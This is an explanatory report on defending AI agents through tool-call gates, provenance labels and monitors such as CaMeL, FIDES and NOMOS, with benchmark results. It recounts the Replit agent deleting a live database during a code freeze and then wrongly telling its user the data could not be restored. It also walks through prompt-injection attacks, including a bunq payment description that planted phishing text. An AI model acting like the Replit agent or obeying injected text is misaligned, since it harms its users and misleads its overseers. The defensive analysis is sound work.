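Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or because asking for a better plan is a normal part of the work.

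In Anthropic's experiment, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, the loss of attention to a repeated signal, could explain the difference, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

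The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the prompts would stop most dangerous commands only if a real developer were several times as attentive as the testers.

People without a software background did better in another experiment, but they still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of them unrequested. Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions, or 40 percent. Of these 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport, but only seven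 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some may have liked the extra help, and no real money or data was at stake.

Yan let another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions they had not requested. People therefore made few decisions in advance and postponed most of them until the agent was waiting for an answer.

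Evidence over longer periods comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each reviewer's period to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on individual lines fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but the agents' code may have improved, which could also explain the additional approvals and fewer comments.

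Developers partly recognise the problem in themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges, which suggests that developers can still review a small number of serious requests carefully.

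To get careful answers, a system therefore has to ask users less often. It can ask only when untrusted data has influenced a tool call, or it can let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits what the agent can reach. Asking too often can lead users to let actions run without prompts, which leaves them with no check at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the user had let actions through without a prompt.

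Limiting the number of approval requests also matters, because a compromised agent can keep asking until somebody gives in. None of the seven systems in which Kodathala and colleagues could measure this had such a limit within a run. Their own gateway has one, but repeated requests still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials against a simulated approver who overlooked some details.

### When the customer is deceived

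A thief can still get the money when the confirmation system works as designed. Suppose a caller claiming to be from the customer's bank says that criminals are emptying her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" one. She types in the account number he gives her, carefully checks that her TAN generator shows that number and the right amount, and confirms. The code is correct because she did approve this payment to this account. In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud, and no improvement to the code or the display can prevent it, because the thief has lied to the customer about the reason for the payment.

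A delay may help by giving the customer time to call someone else. The new EU rules will introduce waiting periods for changes to spending limits, according to Binar, which cites Dutch banks where such a change takes effect only after four hours. Banks may also hold back suspicious instant transfers.

Since October 2024, Britain has made payment firms bear most of the loss by requiring them to reimburse eligible victims. The sending and receiving firms share the liability (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026), so the receiving bank has a reason to look for accounts that thieves use. Firms must reimburse up to £85,000 unless the customer was grossly negligent, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*.

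The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88 percent of the money lost, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Firms rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. These figures exclude cases the rule does not cover, such as international payments.

Early evidence suggests that reimbursement has not increased fraud by making customers careless. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation commissioned by the regulator, found that losses over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the evaluation found no evidence that customers had become significantly less careful. However, the evaluation covers only the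 first year, and victims of long-running scams had often not yet reported them when the data were collected in December 2025, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation*.

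## AI agents: checking each tool call before it runs

People who have to approve every action an agent takes end up approving almost all of them, so software has to make most of these decisions. A tool-call gate is an enforcement point between the model and its tools. It checks each call against fixed rules and runs only the calls they allow. If the rules are only in the agent's prompt, nothing stops a call that breaks them.

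### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and got it back.

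Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored his instructions. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because the model generates a confession the same way it generates any other text, and it had just been wrong about restoring the data.

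The freeze existed only as text that the model read. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin complains that apps like Replit offer no way to enforce a freeze. He says the agent broke a new freeze seconds after he posted that complaint, and that he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to do what it did. SaaStr blames Replit's architecture, which had no place to enforce a freeze.

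Repeating an instruction may make the model less likely to break it. But a prompt only changes how probable each course of action is, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains. If the model requests the deletion anyway, the software carries it out.

Masad's remedy was to separate the development database from the live one. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and only the published app uses the live one. A deletion in such a session can't directly reach the live records, whatever the model has read. The agent can still change the code and the development data, so this is not a code freeze, but it enforces the part of the freeze that mattered most to Lemkin.

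### One tool call through a gate

Suppose an online shop gives its support agent a tool called refund, which takes an order number and an amount. The shop writes this policy for the gate:

```
allow refund(order, amount) if
    order.customer = session.customer
    and days_since_delivery(order) <= 30
    and amount > 0
    and order.refunded + amount <= order.paid
    and (amount <= 100 or an employee approved this call)
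otherwise refuse
```

A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken. The model reads her message and proposes refund(5012, 80). The gate first parses the call and checks that the tool exists, that 5012 is an order number and that 80 is a number. It then collects the facts required to apply the policy. The customer's identity comes from her login session, and the price, delivery date and earlier refunds come from the shop's database. Order 5012 is hers, arrived 12 days ago, cost 80 euros and has had no refund. The refund meets all the policy's conditions, so the gate records 80 euros as refunded, passes the call to the payment service, returns the result to the model and writes the call and the decision to a log.

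An hour later the customer writes that the money hasn't arrived, and the model proposes refund(5012, 80) again. The database now shows a refund of 80 euros, and a second one would bring the total to more than she paid. The gate blocks the call, so the payment service never receives the request. The model gets a message naming the condition that failed, so it can tell the customer that her refund is on its way. The log also records the blocked call, which helps the shop notice an agent that keeps repeating blocked calls.

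The gate records the refund before paying because the payment service might crash halfway, leaving it unclear whether the money went out. The gate in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) works the same way, in that a failed call still uses up the permission. The customer may then need an employee's help to get her refund, but the agent can't pay her twice by retrying.

The source of the facts matters as much as the conditions. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from fields in real tool results and from the user's own messages. If an injected sentence causes the model to write that the user has approved a transfer, the gate ignores the claim because it came from the model. A genuine approval covers one attempt, so a retry needs a new one.

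A gate also needs a rule for missing facts. If an order's delivery date is blank, a prohibition such as "block refunds on orders older than 30 days" doesn't apply, so the refund goes through. The shop's policy instead requires the gate to establish that the order is at most 30 days old, so a blank date blocks the refund. Yu and his co-authors prefer this second form for confirmations and authorisations. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) chose to fail open, which means the call runs if one of their gates crashes. That keeps programming errors from blocking legitimate work, but with refunds, anyone who found an input that crashes the gate could get past it.

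### Hand-written rules and policy languages

The simplest kind of gate is a few lines of ordinary code that enforce one rule. Reddy and his co-authors wrote four for an airline's service agent. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid, one checks baggage charges, one blocks any change to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. Each gate is easy to test, but somebody has to write it and revise it whenever the airline changes its policy.

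A policy language keeps the rules separate from the program, so other software can analyse the rules. In Cedar, a general language for access rules, each rule permits or forbids an action by a particular user or program on a particular resource, under stated conditions. Cedar's analyser can find rules that conflict or never apply. Yu and colleagues describe a project in which a language model translates an agent's instructions into Cedar and the analyser's findings help to correct the translation.

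Progent is a language for writing rules about the tool names and arguments in an agent's calls. People can write the policies by hand, or a language model can generate one for each user request. Progent's developers report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 percent to zero with hand-written policies and to 1.0 percent with generated ones.

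When Yu and colleagues ran the generated version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5 to 5.6 percent. Twelve of the 16 remaining successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. A policy derived from such a request can't restrict the account number, so it allows the attacker's number. None of these attacks succeeded against NOMOS, because its rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. In one of the two tasks, NOMOS also refused the genuine payment because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

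Both gates reduced the share of banking tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, from 79.2 percent with no defense to 62.5 percent with Progent and 70.8 percent with NOMOS. NOMOS's developers made the comparison. They also wrote the banking policy and had revised it after seeing how it affected attack-free runs.

### Compiling rules from a written policy

Companies usually have written policies, and NOMOS turns a policy document into rules for a gate. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a list that people prepared. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the booking is in basic economy. The model proposes rules five times, and a rule is kept only if it appears in most of the runs. Another program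 checks the proposed rules before any reach the gate, which makes its decisions without a language model.

The rules need checking because a gate enforces a badly extracted rule exactly as written. The model turned a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that point. Another rule required the user's confirmation before read-only actions such as looking up a flight's status. The program found structural defects of this kind in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop, and repaired or rejected them. After it merged duplicates and dropped proposals with too few votes, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop.

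The problem persisted with a larger model. In one compilation, a frontier model wrote a rule requiring authentication for all 14 airline tools, although the airline's system had no tool to authenticate anyone. The program that loads the rules caught the error. But it checks each rule separately, and Yu and colleagues constructed two rules that pass individually but together block everything.

A rule can run correctly and still misstate the policy it is meant to enforce. Under a telephone company's policy, the agent had to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule over records of earlier, successful conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A company can run the same test on hand-written rules.

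### Rules that depend on earlier steps

An agent may have permission to read a customer database and to send email. Each action can be harmless by itself, but if the agent emails an outsider after reading the database, it may be leaking customer data. Schneider's rule "No Send after FileRead" is the simplest rule for such sequences. Kaptein and colleagues generalise it in a paper that comes partly from a vendor and contains no experiments. Their policy is a function of the agent's identity, the steps taken so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. The organisation's state matters when several agents work together. For example, a bank must keep its advisers' confidential deals from its traders, but an advisory agent and a trading agent can together break this rule even though each stays within its own permissions.

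*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks sensitivity file by file, because a ban on all sending after any read would stop most useful agents. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, then runs the same upload command again. The gate allows the first upload but blocks the second, because it marked the report as sensitive when the agent copied the list. The mark also follows the data through intermediate copies.

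Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the files, because the command's text may not reveal what it will do. It records which files the command reads and writes, and holds back network requests until it has confirmed that the policy allows them. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, which can cause false alarms. On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless runs on one and 5.0 percent on the other. Its scope excludes actions through programs it can't trace and attacks that break no rule about files or networks.

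Permissions that an agent uses up create a different problem. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, and its second lets it delete file A once. Its task requires deleting A and then B. If the first permission is extended to cover either file, and the gate uses the first permission that fits, deleting A uses up the extended permission and leaves only the second, which doesn't cover B. Extending the permission has broken a task that used to work, and it also allows the agent to delete A twice.

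Agenra can check whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions they wrote. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the earlier sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. But a revision that preserves them can still be unsafe. If an application may send a report once, for example, raising the limit to two keeps every earlier task working but also lets the application send it a second time.

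The cores of Agenra and Tether are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. Such a proof can show that the core applies its rules correctly, and in Tether also that a policy has a stated property, such as blocking network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. These guarantees depend on other software working correctly, including Agenra's translation of policies and Tether's record of what each command did. The proofs also don't make up for missing rules. For example, Agenra's report policy requires the text to be public, but without another rule on where the text came from, the agent could send unrelated public text instead of the report.

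### Tests on an airline's service agent

The airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, are a good test for gates because the airline's tools don't enforce its policy. If a ticket is non-refundable and the agent cancels it anyway, the tool reports success. In the runs that Reddy and colleagues studied, 78 percent of failures left a wrong entry in the database without producing an error message.

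The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, while a second model played the customer. The agent completed 29.6 percent of runs without gates and 42.0 percent with the four gates. Fifteen further runs of each task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. Consistency improved more than the average, with the estimated share of tasks that succeed five times out of five rising from 8 to 26 percent. The gates helped because a forbidden change usually made the task fail anyway, and a refusal gave the agent a chance to try something else.

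Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. It refused 161 calls across the audited runs, none of which appeared in the benchmark's correct solutions. When a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation, the gate still blocked it because it checked the booking directly. The baggage gate refused 42 calls, of which 40 were correct.

With the stronger gpt-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers didn't repeat that test. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. The gates gave no benefit on a shop's tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden calls.

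Yu and colleagues measured violations directly on the same benchmark, using gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model. The agent had the airline's policy in its prompt, yet 66.3 percent of the changes it made broke a clause that the researchers' checker could test. With the compiled gate, the rate was 2.6 percent. On the shop's tasks, the gate lowered the rate from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the airline rate without the gate is 36.8 percent, still far above the rate with it.

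The airline agent also made fewer changes with the gate (116, against 353 without it), so part of the improvement comes from the agent doing less. Still, the share of runs that completed the task without any violation rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent.

### The attacks that a policy permits

An attacker who writes instructions for the model is a harder test than a customer who wants a forbidden refund. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) gave two small open-weight models 13 tasks with injected instructions in the material the models read. They ran 156 attacks on each model under each defence. Four of the defences were monitors outside the model. The weakest only listed the allowed tools. Two also checked the tools' arguments, one more thoroughly than the other. The strictest gave the agent only the permissions its task required and restricted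 what it could send after reading confidential data.

| Defence | Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Marked untrusted text and a model as detector | 10% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Thorough argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1% | 8% |
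| Permissions tied to the task, marked text and detector | 0% | 0% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64 percent of runs and the larger model in 84 percent. Of the 156 attacks, only 2 succeeded against the smaller model and 12 against the larger. All the successful attacks were on one task, in which the agent had to write a report about a pressure reading and the injected text was an instruction to include a false statement. The policy allowed the agent to write the report, and the monitor had no rule about whether it was true.

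The monitor therefore determines which attacks can succeed, and how often they do depends on the model. If the 156 attacks were spread evenly over the tasks, each task had 12, so the smaller model wrote the false report in 2 of 12 runs and the larger one in all 12. Another model might write it more or less often, but as long as the monitor works, no model can carry out an attack that the policy forbids, such as emailing a secret file to a stranger. An operator can find out which attacks remain possible by reading the policy, without predicting how the model will respond to new malicious text.

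This result partly reflects the experiment's design, because the strictest monitor permitted exactly the actions counted as authorised. Real policies rarely match people's intentions so well. The attacks were also fixed in advance. A check outside the model can still let forbidden calls through if it is carelessly written. In a test of 33 disguised versions of forbidden calls, such as misleading web addresses and extra email recipients, the list of tools admitted 27, simple argument checks 18, thorough checks 6 and the strictest monitor 1.

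### Letting the agent apply the rules itself

One objection to gates is that an agent clever enough to do the work should also understand the rules and apply them. Such an agent has an advantage with rules that require judgement. A shop may want to make an exception for a customer whose parcel spent a month in customs, and a fixed 30-day condition can't allow for that. Reddy and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit policies that call for legal interpretation or human judgement. An agent that follows the rules may also notice a harmful action that no rule covers, and it wastes less time on proposals that the gate will refuse.

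But the agent's understanding of the rules doesn't protect the shop when a limit matters most. If a customer lies about the delivery date, even an agent that applies the 30-day rule perfectly will apply it to the wrong date. If injected text takes over the agent, its understanding of the rules no longer controls what it does. Kaptein and colleagues add that checks inside an agent run under its own authority, so an agent that can write code may be able to bypass them, and nobody can update or audit them separately from the agent.

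In the test on the two Qwen models, the warning in the prompt reduced successful attacks on the larger model from 86 to 55 percent but made almost no difference to the smaller one. Nobody has ruled out that better prompting would prevent many of the unintentional mistakes a gate would catch. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether forceful instructions would have raised task success as much as their gates did.

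A shop can do both by giving the agent the full policy, including the parts that need judgement, and having the gate enforce the parts it can check from the database. For the parcel held up in customs, the agent could recommend an exception and an employee could grant it.

### A second model as judge

Alternatively, a second language model can review each call. It can read the whole conversation and assess whether the call makes sense, which fixed rules can't do. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, a detector combined with marks around untrusted text stopped every attack on the larger model. When added to the strictest monitor, it also stopped the false pressure reports, which no rule had covered.

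The judge is still a language model, so an attacker can also write text to deceive it. For this reason, Sistla and colleagues reject model judges as the source of a guarantee. The attacks in the Qwen tests were not designed to deceive the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to their target got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90 percent against most of the defences. Adding the detector also reduced the share of attack-free tasks that the smaller model completed, from 71 percent with the monitor alone to 44 percent.

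Judges make mistakes on plain facts too. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 of their agents' calls and compared its answers with those of their own rule-based checker. The two disagreed on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the judge was wrong according to the records. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. In 43, the policy could be read in more than one way. In three, the judge found real violations that the checker had missed, so the researchers added two rules to the checker. The measured violation rate for the shop's gated agent then rose from 3.3 to 6.9 percent.

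That suggests two good uses for a judge. It can review logs to find missing rules, where a mistake wastes only a person's time. It can also review live calls that the gate has already allowed, with the power to refuse them but never to overrule the gate's refusals. The fixed rules then still protect the shop if the judge is deceived, and a mistaken refusal only blocks legitimate work. The judge does add delay, because it has to read the conversation before each important call. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a system that works this way, their simulated conversations took 74 percent longer on average.

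### Wrong rules, missing rules and lost work

A gate can stop only the violations its rules cover. With the NOMOS gate in place, 40 violations remained on the shop's tasks, and 21 of them broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated missing rules by deleting them at random from their strictest monitor and letting a fully compromised model attack it. On their scale from 0 to 10, average harm was 0.69 with all the rules, 1.62 when each rule had an 80 percent chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60 percent. The severity ratings are the researchers' own, so the rise is more informative than the exact values.

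Even a correct refusal can leave the agent stuck. In one of the airline tasks, the same gate repeatedly refused the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five attempts, as it would have done without a gate. Handing the case to an employee after a set number of refusals would at least get the customer an answer.

Task success falls most when legitimate work looks the same as an attack. In AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, the workplace messaging service, an agent often has to contact people or open links that it finds in messages. When NOMOS replaced a rule that never took effect with one that allowed only targets named by the user, executed attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but success on attack-free tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. Across AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, the gate lowered task success by up to 76 percentage points. A user who asks the agent to invite everyone on a list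 has authorised the invitations without typing any names. A rule that checks only for names in the user's message can't distinguish the people on that list from an address that an attacker added.

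## AI agents: rules based on where data came from

A gate that checks tool names and arguments can still let through a call in which an outsider chose one of the values. Suppose a user asks her agent to email a contract to her lawyer, and the agent takes the lawyer's address from a message in her inbox. The gate allows the email tool and the address is well formed, but if a stranger wrote that message, the contract may go to the stranger. To prevent this, the gate needs the address's provenance, a record of the sources it came from.

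### The two-cent transfer at bunq

The bank bunq has an AI assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) demonstrated that an outsider could influence the assistant by sending a customer €0.02 with text meant for the language model in the description field. When the customer asked for her recent transactions, the software passed the records to the model, including the description. The model followed the planted text and showed her a phishing message that looked like the bank's request to log in again. Such a message can mention her real transactions, because the assistant has access to them.

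The bank already had filters against malicious text. Blue41, the security company that ran the test, says the filters missed this description because it resembled ordinary payment data. It also says that it and the bank confirmed that the bank's fixes work. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI assistants, so it stands to gain from its advice to buy monitoring, but the flaw it found doesn't depend on that advice.

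A source label on the description would record that a third party wrote it. The bank's software can attach the label without judging the text, because the sender always writes that field. The software can then apply fixed rules based on the label. If the customer asks for her balance, the software leaves descriptions out of what the model reads. If she wants a list of transactions, the app can print the descriptions straight from the database and give the model only placeholders. If the model must read a description, the software can label the whole reply and strip any links from it. If the bank later lets the assistant make payments, a gate can refuse any payee or amount that came from a labelled field.

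The rule about replies matters because this attack needed no tool call beyond the lookup the customer had asked for. A gate that checks only tool calls would have let it through, even if every label were correct.

### One email task through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, an agent built around source labels, in 2025. It builds on a pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. In a task adapted from that paper's example, a user writes, "Find Bob's address in the team channel and email him that we meet at 3 pm."

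The planning model receives only this request and the list of tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_email(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the channel's messages and attaches two labels, one for their sources and one for the people who may read them. (CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are not tickets of the kind Hardy proposed.) The interpreter then gives the messages to the reading model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, here an email address. The address inherits the messages' labels. Before sending the email, the interpreter calls the policy, a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with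 a reason.

Suppose a stranger has posted an instruction in the channel to forward the user's files to him. The reading model may well follow it, but it can't call a tool, and its output has to be an email address. The planning model never receives the post, so the program still has three lines, none of which forwards files.

Suppose the stranger instead writes that Bob has a new address. The reading model returns the stranger's address, and the program runs as the user intended except that the email goes to the wrong person. Separating the two models can't prevent this, which is why CaMeL adds the labels. A policy that accepts recipients only from the user's own words or her contacts will refuse the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also counts an altered recipient among the attacks that CaMeL's labels stop.

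The same policy also blocks the email when the channel contains Bob's real address, because both addresses have the same label. The user then has to type or confirm the address. The other label limits what the agent may send. For example, if the user asked the agent to email Bob a summary of a document that only she and Ann may read, the policy could block the email.

### CaMeL's results and its costs

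Most researchers test such systems on the AgentDojo benchmark, which Yu and colleagues also used to test NOMOS. Its 97 ordinary tasks involve simulated office work, travel bookings, a bank and a Slack workspace. Scripts check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the planted instructions.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. In a separate experiment, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) found that an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 79 percent. The set-ups differed, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls that reduction comparatively modest and reports much better security than defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text. When *ToolFence*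 (2026) compared defences on one common version of AgentDojo, CaMeL was significantly slower than those that only change the prompt or filter text.

CaMeL checks a tool call only when the program reaches it, which can waste a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network. The agent might analyse an alert at length before the policy blocks the disconnection because the plan never asked for approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a finite-state machine and checks every path through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT can also require that every plan which opens an incident ticket eventually closes it. Schneider's monitors can't enforce such a rule, but his definition of them excluded mechanisms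 that analyse a program before it runs. CaMeLoT's analysis assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even the restricted version of Python keeps features, such as errors that redirect the program, that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

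### FIDES and hidden values

A program written in advance suits tasks whose steps the user can foresee. If she asks the agent to complete today's tasks from her to-do list, nobody can plan the steps without reading the list. Microsoft's FIDES therefore lets the planning model choose one step at a time, but hides untrusted values from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value a label with two parts, its integrity (trusted or untrusted) and its permitted readers. When the agent combines values, the result is untrusted if any input is, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

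{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Two basic rules use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone influenced the decision and the action's arguments. It may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data. A designer can relax the first rule for a single argument, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

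An ordinary agent's model reads the whole conversation before each step, so after one untrusted email every later decision counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by showing the planning model a variable name in place of the email. Suppose a user wants her three latest emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. The planning model requests the emails and gets a variable. It calls a model without tools to summarise the variable's contents, gets a second variable that holds the summary, and sends the summary to the colleague. The planning model chooses the tool and the recipient without reading the emails. The summary may still be wrong, because the summarising model may follow an instruction in an email to leave everything out.

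Other tasks depend on what the emails say. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that the emails propose, the model without tools can answer yes or no to whether there is one, and FIDES shows the planning model only that answer. An attacker can force a "yes" and get a false meeting into the calendar, but a single bit can't hold an instruction to forward files. Twenty such answers together can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a careful policy would also limit how many the planning model sees.

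Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without a policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policy, none succeeded against either. The policy therefore provides the security, and hiding values in variables lets FIDES complete some tasks that the policy would otherwise block. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policy, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble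 using the variables.

The count of zero excludes attacks that changed only the text of an answer, without redirecting the agent or leaking confidential data. The attack on bunq's assistant was largely of this kind. As tested, FIDES also treats replies to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls, although Costa and colleagues note that a designer can apply the policy to replies too.

Some of the lost tasks fail because of the rule itself. In 44 percent of the banking tasks, the right steps depended on what the agent found in the data, and many of these required it to read a file and follow the instructions there. An agent that follows a file's instructions for its user will also follow instructions added by anyone else who can write to the file.

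### A graph of what influenced each call

The Datalog monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, called FORGE, leaves the agent as it is and adds a record of influences. Each message, tool call and result becomes a point in a graph, with a link from every event to the later events it may have influenced. Because the model reads the whole conversation, each of its messages depends on everything in that conversation. The policy is in Datalog, a language for database queries that can follow chains of links of any length:

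```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Two similar rules define HasSecret. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction, then opens a confidential file and tries to email the supplier. Links lead from both files to the email, so the monitor blocks it. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, the monitor would allow the email.

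In a small test of this rule with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data sent the secret file to the attacker in all five trials. With the monitor, the agent never sent the file and still sent the harmless email in every trial.

The researchers compared two policies inside FORGE on AgentDojo. FIDES's policy refuses consequential calls once untrusted text is in the conversation. The researchers' own provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so it can allow a payment to an account the user named even after the agent has read a stranger's email. All figures are percentages for GPT-4o.

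| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 56.9 | 25.2 |
| Model selects the allowed tools | 72.4 | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| FIDES's policy | 32.2 | 31.0 | 1.0 |
| Provenance policy | 57.3 | 49.4 | 0.8 |

Repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results raised the provenance policy's score in runs without attacks to 62.5 percent and lowered the attack success rate to 0.2 percent. The remaining successful attacks were in the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

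The comparison tests only FIDES's policy, which Palumbo and colleagues ran on AgentDojo's built-in agent. Costa and colleagues had already found that such a policy reduces task completion much more for an ordinary agent than for one that hides untrusted values. Letting a model select the tools in advance reduced task completion far less than either policy did. But that defence relies on the model's selection, and it doesn't stop a payment the user requested from going to a stranger's account.

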